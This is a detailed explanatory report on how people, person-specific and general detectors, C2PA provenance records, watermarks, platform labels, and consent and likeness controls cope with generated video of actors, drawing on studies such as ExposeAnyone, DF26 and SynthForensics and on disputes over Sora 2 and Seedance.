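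These methods cope better with compression because it removes fine detail but preserves the shape and movement of a face. In the same paper, heavy compression lowered the person-specific detector's AUROC by 4.6 points and that of four general detectors by an average of 24.6. Altered lip movements are harder to detect. On one collection of lip-synced videos, the person-specific detector reached only 63.7% because the rest of the face and the head movements still belonged to the right person.

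### ExposeAnyone

ExposeAnyone, which Shiohara and colleagues published in January 2026, learns how a particular person's expressions accompany their speech. It describes each frame with 50 numbers for expression and three for jaw position. It keeps the numbers for face shape separate and fixes them across a person's videos, so that a change in expression is not mistaken for a change in shape. On one test collection, AUROC was 93.5% with this fitting method and 46.8% without it.

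The system first learns how people in general move their faces when they talk, which doesn't require any fake videos. The researchers collected 200,359 eight-second clips, about 445 hours, and trained a diffusion model on sequences of numbers describing facial expressions. During training, the software adds noise to a sequence, and the model uses the accompanying sound to predict that noise.

The researchers then adapt the model to one person by training a small set of extra weights on reference footage while leaving the main network unchanged. With eight short videos, this takes less than 15 minutes on a data-centre graphics processor.

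To test a suspect video, the software extracts the expression numbers, adds noise and asks the network to predict the noise twice, once with the personal weights and once without them. The score is a ratio:

A = average squared error with the personal weights / average squared error without them

Suppose the general model has an error of 0.50 on a real video and the personal weights reduce it to 0.40, for a score of 0.80. On an imitation, the personal weights might raise the error to 0.52, for a score of 1.04. A higher score means that the movements fit the person less well. Dividing by the general error is necessary because some speeches and expressions are harder to predict than others, whoever is speaking.

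The software repeats the test at 60 noise levels, with 64 noise samples at each. It leaves out very light noise, which is too easy to predict, and very heavy noise, which hides nearly everything. An eight-second clip takes about 46 seconds to process. The researchers set a threshold by scoring eight other real videos of the person and adding one, two or three standard deviations to the average. On a Korean test collection, two standard deviations gave the best accuracy, 90.9%.

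### The Sora 2 test

Shiohara and colleagues tested the model on three people who had made their Sora 2 avatars public: the YouTuber iJustine, the investor Mark Cuban and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. For each person, the model was trained on 40 real clips and scored 12 other real clips and 12 generated ones. The researchers based the generated clips on descriptions and transcripts of real videos to keep the subject matter similar.

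ExposeAnyone's AUROC was 98.61% for iJustine, 84.72% for Cuban and 100% for Altman, an average of 94.44%. ID-Reveal, an earlier person-specific detector, averaged 81.02% but did slightly better than ExposeAnyone on Cuban. The best detector that used no reference footage averaged 71.30%.

This result is promising, but the test was very small. Twelve fakes and 12 real clips make 144 pairs per person, so 98.61% means the detector ranked 142 of them correctly. The 12 real clips came from only four videos of each person, so they are less varied than clips from 12 separate videos would be. Three people are too few to show how well the method would work for a whole cast.

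Sound also contributed less than the design might suggest. Removing it lowered the average AUROC on four older datasets only from 95.22% to 93.72%. Most of the evidence apparently lies in how a person's face moves, and the match between face and speech adds a little.

### Famous actors and invented ones

Well-known actors suit this method because there are usually hours of interviews and other real footage of them. The researchers tested reference sets of 15 seconds to two minutes and found that more footage helped. The method could be particularly useful when a replica copies another performer's movements, since the star's face would show somebody else's habits of expression.

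The tests did not cover acting. An actor may change their accent, expressions and way of speaking for a role, so a model trained on interviews might flag a real performance as fake. Adding earlier film roles to the reference footage could help, although a new role may resemble none of them. A replica trained on decades of an actor's films might also reproduce more of the actor's habits than the Sora avatars did.

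The method also tests only whether the person shown gave the performance, so it can miss other alterations to the video. In *Here*, software made Tom Hanks's face younger but the expressions are his own, so a perfect model of his movements should identify the performance as his without detecting the alteration.

A synthetic performer has no original person to supply reference footage. An analyst could train a model on earlier clips of Tilly Norwood, but the model could only test whether a new clip resembles the old ones. If Eline van der Velden acted in those clips, the model might learn her expressions and accept new scenes in which she drives the character. The more consistent Particle6 kept Norwood's manner, the more easily a wholly generated scene would pass.

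## How well people and detectors recognise generated video

People who come across a clip of a young Val Kilmer or of Tilly Norwood online usually have no reference footage or detector, so they have to judge it by eye. Shykula and colleagues tested how well people and nine detectors recognise generated video, using the same collection for both. The collection, DF26, covers only a single person speaking to a camera, an audience or an interviewer.

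DF26 contains 271 real clips and 2,420 generated ones. Google's Gemini 2.5 wrote a description of each real clip based on four frames, and seven generators made matching clips from the description. Three of the generators are open models, which also made a second version starting from the real clip's first frame. The other four are commercial systems and worked from text alone. They generated no clips of official statements, such as press briefings, because of restrictions on the platform the researchers used.

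The clips last about five seconds, and viewers watched them without sound. The researchers rejected source videos with captions, logos or more than one visible person, which removed some easy clues.

### How viewers did on DF26

The viewers were volunteers, mostly students at technical universities. In each session, a volunteer labelled 30 clips as real or fake and could replay each one up to ten times. The researchers collected 232 sessions without recording who took part, and estimate from the timing that 118 people did. Only a third of the clips came from DF26, and the rest came from Celeb-DF++ and DeepSpeak v2, two collections made up largely of face swaps, reenacted faces and altered lips.

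The volunteers recognised 52.6% of the DF26 fakes, compared with 74.5% of those from Celeb-DF++ and 69.8% of those from DeepSpeak v2. They did about equally well on the real clips from all three, with 76.0% correct on DF26. (The paper's counts for the separate generators add up to 51.1% of the DF26 fakes, slightly below its headline figure.)

The viewers tested by Shykula and colleagues had some ability to tell generated clips from real ones, since they called 52.6% of the generated clips fake but only 24% of the real ones. If they had been unable to tell the difference, they would have called about 24% of both fake. Shykula and colleagues describe 52.6% as barely above chance, but 50% is the chance level only for viewers who call half of all clips fake. Their paper's subtitle, "We Cannot Tell Fake From Real Anymore", is therefore too strong. With equal numbers of real and generated clips,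 these viewers would get 64.3% right overall. The equivalent figures are 75.0% for Celeb-DF++ and 71.3% for DeepSpeak v2.

By this standard, only one set of clips fooled people completely. When Lightricks's LTX 2.3 started from a real frame, viewers called its clips fake 25.2% of the time, almost exactly as often as real ones. Viewers recognised 35% of the clips that the three open generators made from a real frame, and 58% of those that all seven generators made from text. A real frame supplies a convincing face, room and lighting, and the picture has little time to drift from them in a five-second clip. This is a problem for actors, because a company that wants to copy a real person usually has a photograph to start from.

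Grok Imagine 1.0, from SpaceXAI, had the highest viewer-preference score of the seven generators but was not the most deceptive. The volunteers recognised 76.5% of its clips as generated. Voters in such rankings choose the video they prefer, and a polished clip may look suspicious when it is supposed to come from a webcam.

Mixing the collections may also have affected the answers, because a volunteer who has just seen a crude face swap may find the next DF26 clip realistic by comparison. If so, viewers who saw only DF26 would recognise somewhat more of its fakes.

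### Other studies of viewers

Studies with different viewers and subject matter give similar overall results. Xue, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Sure Enough to Share?*, tested 973 American adults in November 2025. Each watched 18 silent clips of everyday scenes, half of them generated with Sora 2, Veo 3 or Midjourney. On average, they classified 62.5% of the clips correctly. They recognised 61.5% of the generated clips and 63.5% of the real ones, so they had no general tendency to answer "real".

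A smaller study included film-style scenes. Sarfraz, Karim and Kim (2025), in *Synthetic Realities*, showed 87 people 36 silent clips of 8 to 12 seconds and found an overall accuracy of 60%. Viewers recognised 43% of the clips that Veo 3 had made from text, and 55% of those with a film theme. Only two clips had a film theme, so one unusually good or bad clip could have changed the 55% figure a great deal.

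In that study, clips made from still images were the easiest to recognise, at 79%, whereas in DF26 they were the hardest. Sarfraz and colleagues used a different generator for each method, so their result may reflect the weakness of the older LTX model they used for images more than a weakness of the method itself. The newer LTX model in DF26 also started from an image, and was the one that fooled viewers completely.

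An older meta-analysis, *As good as chance*, covered 56 papers with 86,155 participants and put average accuracy on video lower, at 57.3%. The 95% interval ran from 47.8% to 66.6%, so the result is compatible with guessing. The literature search ended in October 2024, before the current generators existed, and the figure is therefore mainly of historical interest. The gap between it and the newer 62.5% does not show that people have improved, because the fakes, the viewers and the tests all differ.

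Strategies such as training with feedback or support from AI help somewhat, raising accuracy to 65.1% across all types of media in the same meta-analysis. In *Are humans able to discriminate between real and deepfake faces?*, Stockner, Convertino and colleagues (2026) found 62.2% accuracy in experiments that tried to improve people's recognition of faces, and cautioned against reading much practical value into the result. At these rates, people are wrong in more than a third of cases, which is far too often to establish whether an actor really played a scene.

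Viewers' confidence is also a poor guide to their accuracy. The least accurate quarter of viewers in Xue and colleagues' study got 45% of the clips right and reported an average certainty of 62%, while the most accurate quarter got 82% right and reported 67%. An online commenter who is sure that a scene is AI-generated therefore provides little more evidence than one who only suspects it.

### Nine detectors on DF26

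The nine detectors were trained on FaceForensics++, a 2019 collection of manipulated faces. They reached AUROCs of 75.6% to 94.3% on the more recent face manipulations in Celeb-DF++, but only 44.0% to 69.7% on DF26. DFD-FCG, which examines changes over time, had the largest drop, from 94.3% to 49.8%. GenD-PE, which scores single frames, did best.

The averages conceal large differences between generators:

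| Generator | Starting point | Fakes recognised by viewers | Lowest and highest detector AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok Imagine 1.0 | Text | 76.5% | 13.6%–66.5% |
| Wan 2.6 | Text | 75.2% | 29.0%–88.3% |
| Kling 3.0 | Text | 58.5% | 27.4%–72.1% |
| Veo 3.1 | Text | 47.5% | 21.3%–76.6% |
| Wan 2.2 | Text | 52.1% | 30.4%–92.9% |
| Wan 2.2 | Real frame | 33.6% | 61.3%–87.7% |
| HunyuanVideo 1.5 | Text | 42.7% | 56.7%–84.5% |
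| HunyuanVideo 1.5 | Real frame | 46.0% | 41.1%–64.8% |
| LTX 2.3 | Text | 45.4% | 41.3%–71.4% |
| LTX 2.3 | Real frame | 25.2% | 61.1%–83.8% |

Eight of the nine detectors scored below 50% on both Grok Imagine and Veo 3.1. Effort scored lowest, with 13.6% on Grok Imagine. Given one Grok clip and one real clip chosen at random, Effort would rate the real clip as more likely to be fake about 86 times in 100.

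Effort separated the two groups well, which a detector that guesses cannot do, but it rated the real footage as more likely to be fake than Grok's videos. Perhaps its training had linked fakes with blur or irregular noise, and ordinary webcam footage has more of both than Grok's clean pictures.

Reversing Effort's scores would give an AUROC of 86.4% on Grok Imagine, but would lower its AUROC on HunyuanVideo's text-to-video clips from 68.8% to 31.2%. An analyst would therefore need to know which generator made a clip to interpret its score, and knowing that would already establish that the clip was generated.

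People and detectors often failed on different clips. Viewers recognised three quarters of the Grok clips as generated, though most detectors ranked these as more authentic than real footage. Viewers could not recognise the LTX clips that started from a real frame, but the three best detectors had AUROCs of about 80% to 84% on those. A person and a detector together might therefore do better than either alone, though the study did not test this.

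### Videos that circulated in 2024

Detectors were failing on unfamiliar material before these generators existed. For *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, Chandra, Lee and colleagues (2025) collected 45 hours of video that people had flagged as suspicious on social media or submitted to the free detection service TrueMedia.org during 2024. Three open detectors that had reached AUROCs of 87% to 96% on their original test data scored between 50% and 63% on this collection. The best commercial detector reached an AUROC of 79% and labelled 78% of the videos correctly.

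Those results are for the detectors and fakes of 2024. BitMind's detector has since done slightly better on the same collection, and the fakes have changed too.

Chandra and colleagues estimate that trained analysts could label at least 90% of the videos correctly, based on how rarely their own labellers disagreed. As well as watching the videos, those labellers searched for the original footage, checked who had published it and read reports by fact-checkers. The estimate therefore reflects investigation more than the ability to recognise a fake by looking at it. For an unreleased film, there may be no public original to find.

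An older finding is that detectors' accuracy was 31% lower on videos containing both real and altered faces than on other videos, because most detectors are designed for clips that are entirely real or entirely fake. A film scene in which one digital replica talks to three real actors could cause the same problem. Training the detectors on part of the collection reduced the gap for mixed-face videos to about 17%, but the gap for changes outside the face, such as an altered body or object, grew from 17% to 35%.

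### SynthForensics and heavy compression

Leotta and colleagues built a much larger collection, SynthForensics, with 20,445 clips of four to six seconds each from eight open generators. People checked every clip for faults such as impossible anatomy, and the researchers changed the settings and regenerated faulty clips until they were acceptable. This is closer to what a production does than using the first attempt, since a director also discards bad takes.

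Leotta and colleagues used this collection to test the 12 face-based detectors whose AUROC was on average 27 points lower on generated people than on face swaps. They also tested three detectors designed for synthetic video. These did no better, with AUROCs from 41% to 71% across three test sets, each pairing generated clips with different real footage.

The researchers then compressed the real and generated clips in the same way to imitate online distribution. On the main test set, the average AUROC of all 15 detectors fell from 68% before lossy compression to about 63% at an ordinary setting and 45% at a very heavy one. The paper emphasises this 23-point loss, but the losses on the other two sets were 8 and 13 points, so the effect depends a good deal on the real footage used for comparison.

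Heavy compression hurt the strongest detectors most, reducing DFD-FCG from 86.6% to 54.5% and GenConViT from 83.6% to 50.6%. Leotta and colleagues attribute these losses to the destruction of fine detail. NSG-VD, one of the three detectors designed for synthetic video, rose from 59.0% to 64.5%. Heavy compression visibly spoils the picture, so the loss of about six points under ordinary compression is probably a better guide to how detectors would perform on a trailer on its official channel.

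The researchers also asked 118 people to compare pairs of clips side by side. When one clip was real and the other was generated, participants found the real one more realistic 39% of the time and the generated one 24% of the time, and saw no difference in the remaining 37%. Nearly half of these participants had a background in AI or computer vision.

As in DF26, clips that convinced people were not necessarily hard for software to detect. Participants flagged clips from SkyReels-V2 as fake less often than those from any other generator, but the detectors averaged about 79% on its text-to-video clips, compared with 50.5% on LTX-2.3's.

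### What retraining repaired

These results look bleak partly because most of the detectors had never seen a fully generated person in training. When Leotta and colleagues retrained nine of them on SynthForensics clips, most recovered, but the cost in skill on older fakes varied widely:

| Detector | Generated people, before | Generated people, after | Older face manipulations, before | Older face manipulations, after |
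|---|---|---|---|---|
| FTCN | 44.8% | 98.4% | 99.7% | 57.1% |
| AltFreezing | 56.1% | 99.1% | 98.6% | 65.5% |
| RECCE | 79.5% | 98.0% | 99.2% | 88.8% |
| Effort | 70.3% | 96.4% | 98.1% | 92.4% |
| DFD-FCG | 86.6% | 92.8% | 99.6% | 99.4% |

FTCN and AltFreezing improved the most but also lost the most ability from their earlier training, while DFD-FCG gained only six points and lost almost none. The researchers deliberately left out the usual techniques for preserving earlier learning, so a company could probably reduce these losses. It could also run separate detectors for face swaps and for generated people.

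A harder test for a detector is to recognise video from a generator it was not trained on. Leotta and colleagues trained the nine detectors from scratch on clips from four generators and tested them on the other four. Seven of the nine scored between 87.6% and 98.8% on the unfamiliar generators, not far below their results on the familiar ones. On older face manipulations, however, all but one scored between 50% and 65%.

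These results are encouraging, but the conditions were favourable. All eight generators were open models of broadly similar design, and the researchers reported results only for uncompressed clips. The generated clips also came in several resolutions and frame rates, so a detector might have learned clues that have little to do with generation.

DF26 provides a smaller test that includes commercial systems. Shykula and colleagues retrained their best detector, GenD-PE, on official statements from one open generator at a time, using the versions generated from a real frame. The training set was tiny because there are only 71 real clips of official statements. They then tested each retrained detector on the direct-to-camera and interview clips from all seven generators.

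Training on HunyuanVideo raised the detector's AUROC from 66.5% to 96.8% on Grok Imagine and from 76.6% to 95.6% on Veo 3.1, although the detector had seen no clips from either. It may have learned partly to recognise strong compression, because the HunyuanVideo files have only about a quarter of the bitrate of the real ones. But compression cannot explain all of the improvement, because the Grok and Veo files have bitrates fairly close to those of the real clips.

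The same training did not help with Kling 3.0, where the score fell from 71.0% to 69.9%, and it reduced the score on LTX clips made from a real frame from 86.5% to 67.0%. The detector's average score across all generators still rose from 76.0% to 82.3%. Training on Wan 2.2 instead left the average almost unchanged at 76.6%, and training on LTX lowered it to 72.3%. Much of the original failure therefore came from outdated training data, as Shykula and colleagues conclude, but there is no obvious way to predict which new examples will help.

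BitMind continually retrains its detector on the output of many generators, so its performance doesn't depend on choosing the right one. Miyachi and Uys tested a version frozen on 15 April 2026 on 17,039 generated videos that people made more than two months later. It flagged 80% of them, much better than most detectors' results on DF26 would suggest, and the rate held steady over the three weeks of the test.

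But the company was testing its own product, and the new material contained no real videos, so the test could not measure false alarms. On the 2024 videos, with the same threshold, the detector flagged 58% of the fakes and 14% of the real clips.

### When most videos are real

False alarms matter most when fakes are rare. If 1% of the videos on a site are fake, and a detector is wrong 35.9% of the time on both real and fake videos, about 98% of the videos it flags as fake will be real. The 35.9% figure was GenD-PE's equal error rate on DF26 before retraining, the lowest of the nine detectors.

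Out of 10,000 videos, 100 are fake, and the detector flags about 64 of them. It also flags 3,554 of the 9,900 real ones. Only 64 of the 3,618 flagged videos, or about 1.8%, are fake. In general, if p is the share of videos that are fake and e is the error rate, then:

share of flagged videos that are fake = p(1 − e) / [p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e]

DFD-FCG had an error rate of 12.3% on Celeb-DF++. At that rate, in a set of 10,000 videos that included 100 fakes, it would flag 88 fakes and 1,218 real videos. Only about 6.7% of the flagged videos would be fake, even though the detector would classify nearly nine in ten videos correctly.

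At the 35.9% error rate, a clean result also lowers the chance that a video is fake only from 1% to about 0.6%.

A detector's flags are more reliable when there is already a reason for suspicion. If half of the disputed scenes that reach a union's investigators are generated, 64.1% of the flagged scenes will be fake at the higher error rate and 87.7% at the lower one. A detector can therefore help investigate a complaint even if it would be useless for scanning every upload. But at the lower error rate, about one flagged scene in eight would still be real, so an investigator would want to see the production's records before accusing anyone.

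### From short clips to feature films

A five-second silent clip gives a viewer much less evidence than a film does. There is no voice to judge or compare with the lips, and hardly any time for a face or a prop to change. A clip of a person sitting and talking also leaves out the slaps, forks and breaking glasses that generators still have trouble with. People would probably recognise video from the same generators more often in longer scenes with sound, but none of these experiments measured the difference.

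Other conditions in a cinema would make recognition harder. The participants knew that some clips might be fake and could replay them, whereas a film audience is following the story and has usually had no warning. Filmmakers can also discard poor takes, repair bad frames by hand and cut away before a mistake becomes obvious.

The test footage also differs from feature films. DF26 contains webcam recordings, press-room footage and interviews, and the real clips in SynthForensics come from YouTube, laboratory recordings and celebrity footage. Feature films have elaborate lighting, heavy colour grading, make-up and conventional visual effects, any of which might cause a detector trained on ordinary video to flag a real shot as generated. The published error rates could be too high or too low for feature films.

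Even a low error rate per shot adds up over a whole film. A detector that wrongly flags 1% of real shots will flag about 15 shots in a 1,500-shot film with no generated performances. Viewers' errors add up too. If a viewer wrongly suspects 24% of real clips, as in DF26, and judges each shot independently, there is a 94% chance that they will suspect at least one of ten real shots. Real viewers do not judge shots independently, but the calculation helps explain how a film with no generated actors could be accused of using them.

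DF26 is much more relevant to short advertisements and social media clips in which an invented presenter talks to the camera. Its volunteers were mostly technically educated students and had been asked to look for fakes, but they still missed 42% of the people generated from text. Viewers who are not looking for fakes would presumably miss more.

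## Origin records, watermarks and likeness controls

Neither viewers nor detectors can reliably recognise generated video from the picture alone, so a disputed clip often needs other evidence. A camera or generator can attach a signed record of origin to each file, or hide a watermark in the picture. A generator can also block attempts to copy a real person's face, and a platform can search new uploads for the faces of people who have enrolled. All these methods require a company that handles the video to cooperate.

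### Signed records under the C2PA standard

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group, publishes the best-known standard for provenance records, which it calls Content Credentials. A record contains statements about the file, called assertions, for example that a certain camera recorded it or that an AI model generated it. A claim ties the assertions together, and a digital signature covers the claim. C2PA's *Content Credentials* calls the package a manifest.

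A hash links the manifest to one particular video. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short number, and changing a single pixel gives a completely different number. The software computes a hash of the video data and puts it in the claim. The signer then uses a secret key to compute the signature:

h = H(video data)

s = Sign(secret key, claim containing h)

Only the holder of the secret key can produce the signature, which anyone can check with the matching public key. A viewer's software recomputes the hash, checks the signature and looks up the signer on a list of trusted organisations. If somebody changes a frame, the hash no longer matches, and if they also replace the hash in the claim with the new one, the signature fails. A trusted time-stamp lets the software confirm years later that the signer's credentials were valid on the day of signing.

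A successful check shows who signed the record and that the file has not changed since, but not that the assertions are true. C2PA bases trust on the signer's identity, so a viewer who accepts a studio's record is trusting the studio.

An origin record could still be very useful in film. For *Here*, it could show that Tom Hanks acted a scene and that software then changed his face, which a detector could not establish from the finished picture. An actor accused of leaving a scene to a replica could point to signed camera files. But a finished film combines material from many programs, and each has to preserve the record.

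Social media platforms usually recompress uploads, which changes the video data. Even if the platform keeps the manifest, the old hash no longer matches the file, so verification fails unless the platform signs a new manifest that refers to the old one. If the platform discards the manifest, viewers lose the signer, the date and the editing history, and the file looks like one that never had a record. *SynthID-Image* (2025), a paper on Google's watermark, notes that metadata is often lost by accident and that anyone can easily remove it.

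The standard partly solves the problem of lost records by letting a manifest also refer to a watermark or a fingerprint, which is a short description of the picture that survives moderate changes. Software can use either one to find a stored copy of the record. This works only if somebody has kept a copy, and a fingerprint match is less certain than a matching hash because two similar videos can have similar fingerprints.

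### How a watermark works

A watermark is harder to lose than metadata because it is part of the picture. Google's SynthID uses one network, the encoder, to make small changes to a finished image, and another, the decoder, to find them later. Networks of this kind usually train together. If x is the picture, m the hidden message, E the encoder and D the decoder, a typical training objective is to minimise:

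mean of [difference between x and E(x, m) + λ · error in reading m from D(T(E(x, m)))]

Here T is random damage, such as compression or cropping. The first term penalises visible changes, and the second penalises mistakes in reading the message after the damage. A larger λ gives a watermark that survives damage better but is easier to see.

Because SynthID adds its mark after generation, it works with any generator. *SynthID-Image* explains that Google can adapt the message to different models and users, so a mark can carry more than the label "AI-generated". But since marking is a separate step, anyone who runs an open model on their own computer can skip it.

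The decoder also needs a rule for when a partly damaged message counts as a mark. Suppose the message has 32 bits and an unmarked picture matches each one by chance half the time. If the decoder requires all 32 to match, it will wrongly accept only about one unmarked picture in 4.3 billion, but it will miss a real mark if a single bit is damaged. Requiring only 28 matches allows for four damaged bits, but wrongly accepts about one unmarked picture in 104,000, which would cause many false alarms on a large platform. A 64-bit message could tolerate eight errors and wrongly accept only one picture in 3.6 billion, but the encoder would have to hide twice as many bits. SynthID's designers also considered when the system should give no answer.

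### What a mark proves

*SynthID-Image* reports state-of-the-art results for one version of the system, but the developer was testing its own product. Watermarks also survive ordinary compression more easily than a deliberate attack. Researchers have repeatedly removed other invisible watermarks while leaving the picture looking much the same. In August 2026, Indicator, an online publication about digital deception, found detectors for only six of 13 companies and fooled all but one of those detectors.

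A missing mark therefore proves very little. The video may be real, it may come from a generator that adds no mark, or it may have lost its mark after it was made. Suppose that 100 of 200 disputed clips are generated, that 60 of those come from generators that add marks, and that the decoder can still read 50 of the marks. The 150 clips without a readable mark then include 50 generated ones. Failing to find a mark lowers the chance that a clip is generated only from a half to a third, which is far from enough to conclude that it is real.

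Detecting a watermark is much stronger evidence than failing to detect one, but it can mislead in a film. If an effects artist extends the street behind an actor with a generator that watermarks its output, the whole shot may carry the watermark even though the actor really played the scene. To prove that the performance is real, the production needs a record of what the artist changed, so watermarks and provenance records work better together.

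### How often platforms show a label

Most viewers will never inspect a manifest or run a decoder, so they depend on the platform to read the data and display a label. In October 2025, Indicator tested whether platforms do this by publishing 516 posts with AI-generated images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms correctly labelled 169 of them, or about a third.

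Indicator repeated the test in March 2026 with more than 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. Its *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress* reports that LinkedIn and Pinterest did best, with 67% labelled. YouTube labelled roughly half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled only 15 of 105 images and was the only platform that had not improved since October.

Whether a post got a label depended on the generator, the device used for the upload and the platform. Meta did not seem to add Content Credentials to the output of its own meta.ai, although it sits on C2PA's steering committee. LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube labelled everything that came from OpenAI's models, according to *AI disclosure on social media a work in progress*, published by IPTC, a standards body for the news industry. IPTC's managing director, Brendan Quinn, told Indicator that platforms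 "simply need the will to prioritize it", and the consistent labelling of OpenAI's files suggests he is largely right that technology is not the obstacle.

These conditions were favourable because the files came from large companies that had promised to mark their output. A person who wants to deceive viewers can choose a generator whose developer has made no such promise. In a 2025 study, the research group AI Forensics instead examined posts already appearing in search results. It found labels on only around half of the posts with synthetic imagery on TikTok and 23% on Instagram, though the Instagram figure comes from just 13 posts.

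YouTube's rate may have risen since March. In May 2026, YouTube moved its labels to more visible positions and expanded automatic labelling based on C2PA data and SynthID, according to PPC Land's *YouTube adds 4 dispute categories for AI likeness claims that block videos* (2026).

### Generators that require consent

A label tells viewers that a clip is artificial but does not protect an actor who never agreed to appear in it. Generators can try to prevent such clips by rejecting prompts that name a performer, refusing photographs of real people, or comparing the finished frames with known faces before the user sees them. A name filter is weak on its own because the network may still associate a famous role with the actor who played it.

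OpenAI's Sora 2 combined blocking with a consent system. Users could record their own face and voice as a "character", decide who else could use it, and withdraw that access at any time. OpenAI's *Creating with Sora safely* says the company also took measures to block depictions of public figures who had not set up a character. Withdrawing access can prevent new videos but does not delete copies that people have already downloaded.

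Such controls apply only to the company's own service. Open models such as Wan 2.2 run on the user's computer, where nobody checks the prompt, and a small fine-tuning file can enable them to reproduce a particular actor's face.

### Sora 2 and Bryan Cranston

OpenAI launched Sora 2 on 30 September 2025. In *Launching Sora responsibly* (2025), the company promised a visible watermark and C2PA data on every video, and internal search tools that could trace a clip back to Sora. Its policy already required people to opt in before anyone could copy their voice or likeness.

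The safeguards did not enforce that policy. During the invite-only launch, users generated footage of *Breaking Bad* star Bryan Cranston without his consent. TheWrap's *OpenAI Works With SAG-AFTRA, Agencies on Sora 2 Guardrails* reports that Cranston alerted SAG-AFTRA. Other users generated videos of Martin Luther King Jr. using racist language, and OpenAI paused depictions of him only after his estate asked it to, according to TheWrap's *OpenAI Pauses Sora 2 Depictions of Martin Luther King Jr*.

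The Motion Picture Association, which represents the major Hollywood studios, complained separately about copyright, saying that videos infringing its members' films and characters had "proliferated" on the service. Duncan Crabtree-Ireland of SAG-AFTRA told NPR that rights holders could not feasibly find every use of their material (MPR News, 2025). That is a strong argument for requiring permission in advance, because if performers have to object to each clip, those with the least money to spend on searching will have the least protection.

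On 20 October, OpenAI, Cranston, SAG-AFTRA and several talent-agency bodies issued a joint statement, reprinted in Geek Therapy's *SAG-AFTRA, OpenAI, Bryan Cranston Collaborate to Ensure Voice and Likeness Protections* (2025). OpenAI expressed regret for the "unintentional generations", said it had strengthened its guardrails and promised to respond quickly to complaints. All the signatories backed a proposed federal law on digital replicas.

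The statement does not explain why the original safeguards failed or how often the new ones fail. The outcome also depended heavily on who complained. Cranston was famous and had the support of a union and a large agency, but he still had to discover the problem himself. An actor with a few small television parts might never have learned that such clips existed.

OpenAI announced on 24 March 2026 that it would close Sora, before anyone could see whether the arrangement would last. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) attributes the closure to a shortage of computing power and a shift towards business products. The decision also ended a partnership in which Disney would have licensed characters such as Mickey Mouse for use on Sora, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Discontinues Support for Sora, Winds Down Disney Deal* (2026). The app went offline on 26 April, and OpenAI scheduled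 developers' access to end on 24 September.

Clips that people had downloaded remain in circulation. OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation* says the company will permanently delete data associated with people's use of the service. If that includes the records behind its internal search tools, Sora clips that have lost their C2PA data and visible mark will be harder to trace. If Sora returns, performers will need to know whether the 2025 promises apply to the new version.

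### Seedance 2.0 and the film stars

ByteDance's Seedance 2.0 provoked a similar dispute in February 2026. Users produced many clips with copies of film stars, and the MPA sent ByteDance a cease-and-desist letter. The headline of a Russian film-industry report, Фильм Про's *Как Голливуд заставил создателей TikTok защищать лица Брэда Питта и Тома Круза*, names Brad Pitt and Tom Cruise.

ByteDance and the MPA settled their differences on 17 August. Their agreement covers Seedance and ByteDance's image generator, Seedream, according to Business Standard's *China's ByteDance signs AI copyright pact with Hollywood trade group* (2026). Chen (2026) reports in *ByteDance agrees to reel in its AI models to protect Hollywood IPs* that the agreement is a memorandum of understanding. Such documents often record the parties' intentions without creating legally enforceable duties.

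ByteDance has, however, added safeguards to its Seedance platform, according to TechNode's *ByteDance adds AI guardrails after MPA copyright dispute* (2026). In a test, the newer Seedance 2.5 blocked attempts to use Hollywood's intellectual property. It also refused to make deepfakes of Cruise and Pitt, according to PlayGround.ru's *Seedance 2.5 начал блокировать создание дипфейков Круза и Питта*.

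The agreement may give actors only limited protection. The MPA represents studios, and news reports describe the agreement as a copyright pact. A studio usually owns the copyright in a film and its characters, but the right of publicity covers an actor's face. A new clip of Cruise fighting in an invented street might copy nothing from any film, so a filter that protected only the studios' works could let it through.

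Cruise and Pitt are also the easiest faces to protect, because any company would put them on a list of faces to block. Such a list does not help a working actor the company has never heard of. ByteDance could protect everyone by refusing all photographs of real people, but it would then turn away productions whose actors had agreed. To accept those productions and still refuse the rest, it would have to verify consent for each face, much as OpenAI tried to do with characters.

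### YouTube's search for enrolled faces

Some generators will always lack such controls, so performers also need a way to find copies after they are posted. YouTube built its likeness detection tool with the Creative Artists Agency, a large talent agency. The tool expanded from a pilot in 2025 to YouTube's paid creators that October and to every creator aged 18 or over in May 2026 (Rijo, *Likeness detection*, 2026). It is still experimental and unavailable in some countries. Since April, celebrities have been able to use it without a channel, according to YouTube's *Expanding likeness detection to the entertainment industry* (2026).

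In the standard procedure, a creator enrolls by agreeing to biometric searching, then supplying a government photo ID and a short selfie video. YouTube uses the selfie video and images from the creator's own uploads to make a template, a mathematical description of the face. It searches each new upload once for faces that fit an enrolled template. It does not search older videos, so it will miss a replica posted before the creator enrolled.

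The enrolled person or a representative reviews matches in a queue and can ask YouTube to remove a video on privacy grounds, make a copyright complaint if it reuses the person's own footage, or leave it online. YouTube does not grant every request. It considers whether the video is realistic, identifies the person, and has value as parody or satire, and whether the uploader disclosed the alteration. For a public figure, it also considers what the video shows them doing, such as committing a crime.

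In August 2026 YouTube described a stronger remedy, the likeness claim, which can block a video completely. The uploader can dispute a claim on four grounds:

- The person gave explicit consent.
- The video is parody, satire or in the public interest.
- Nobody altered the footage or made it with AI.
- The person named in the claim does not appear.

PPC Land notes that a likeness claim does not result in a strike against the channel, but it also gives the performer no share of the advertising income, which a copyright claim sometimes does. A performer who would be willing to license a popular clip can therefore only block it or leave it up. A video can be claimed even if it is private or labelled as AI-generated. If a studio uploads a private rough cut containing a digital replica, the video could be blocked, and the studio would then have to show that the performer had consented.

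### False matches and the data given up

Face matching can return real footage of a person as well as replicas. YouTube warns that its results may include genuine clips, such as excerpts from a creator's own videos on other channels. For a film actor, that could mean every copied trailer and interview. Users can sort matches by number of views, which helps, but an agency might still have to watch hundreds of real clips to find one replica. A trace-based detector could put the most suspicious clips first, if it worked well enough on compressed video.

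The tool may also match the wrong person. As an illustration, if a system made one false match in every 100 million comparisons and a million people had enrolled, about 1% of the unenrolled faces in new videos would match somebody's template. A tool that worked well in a small pilot could therefore produce many more mistakes once every adult creator can join.

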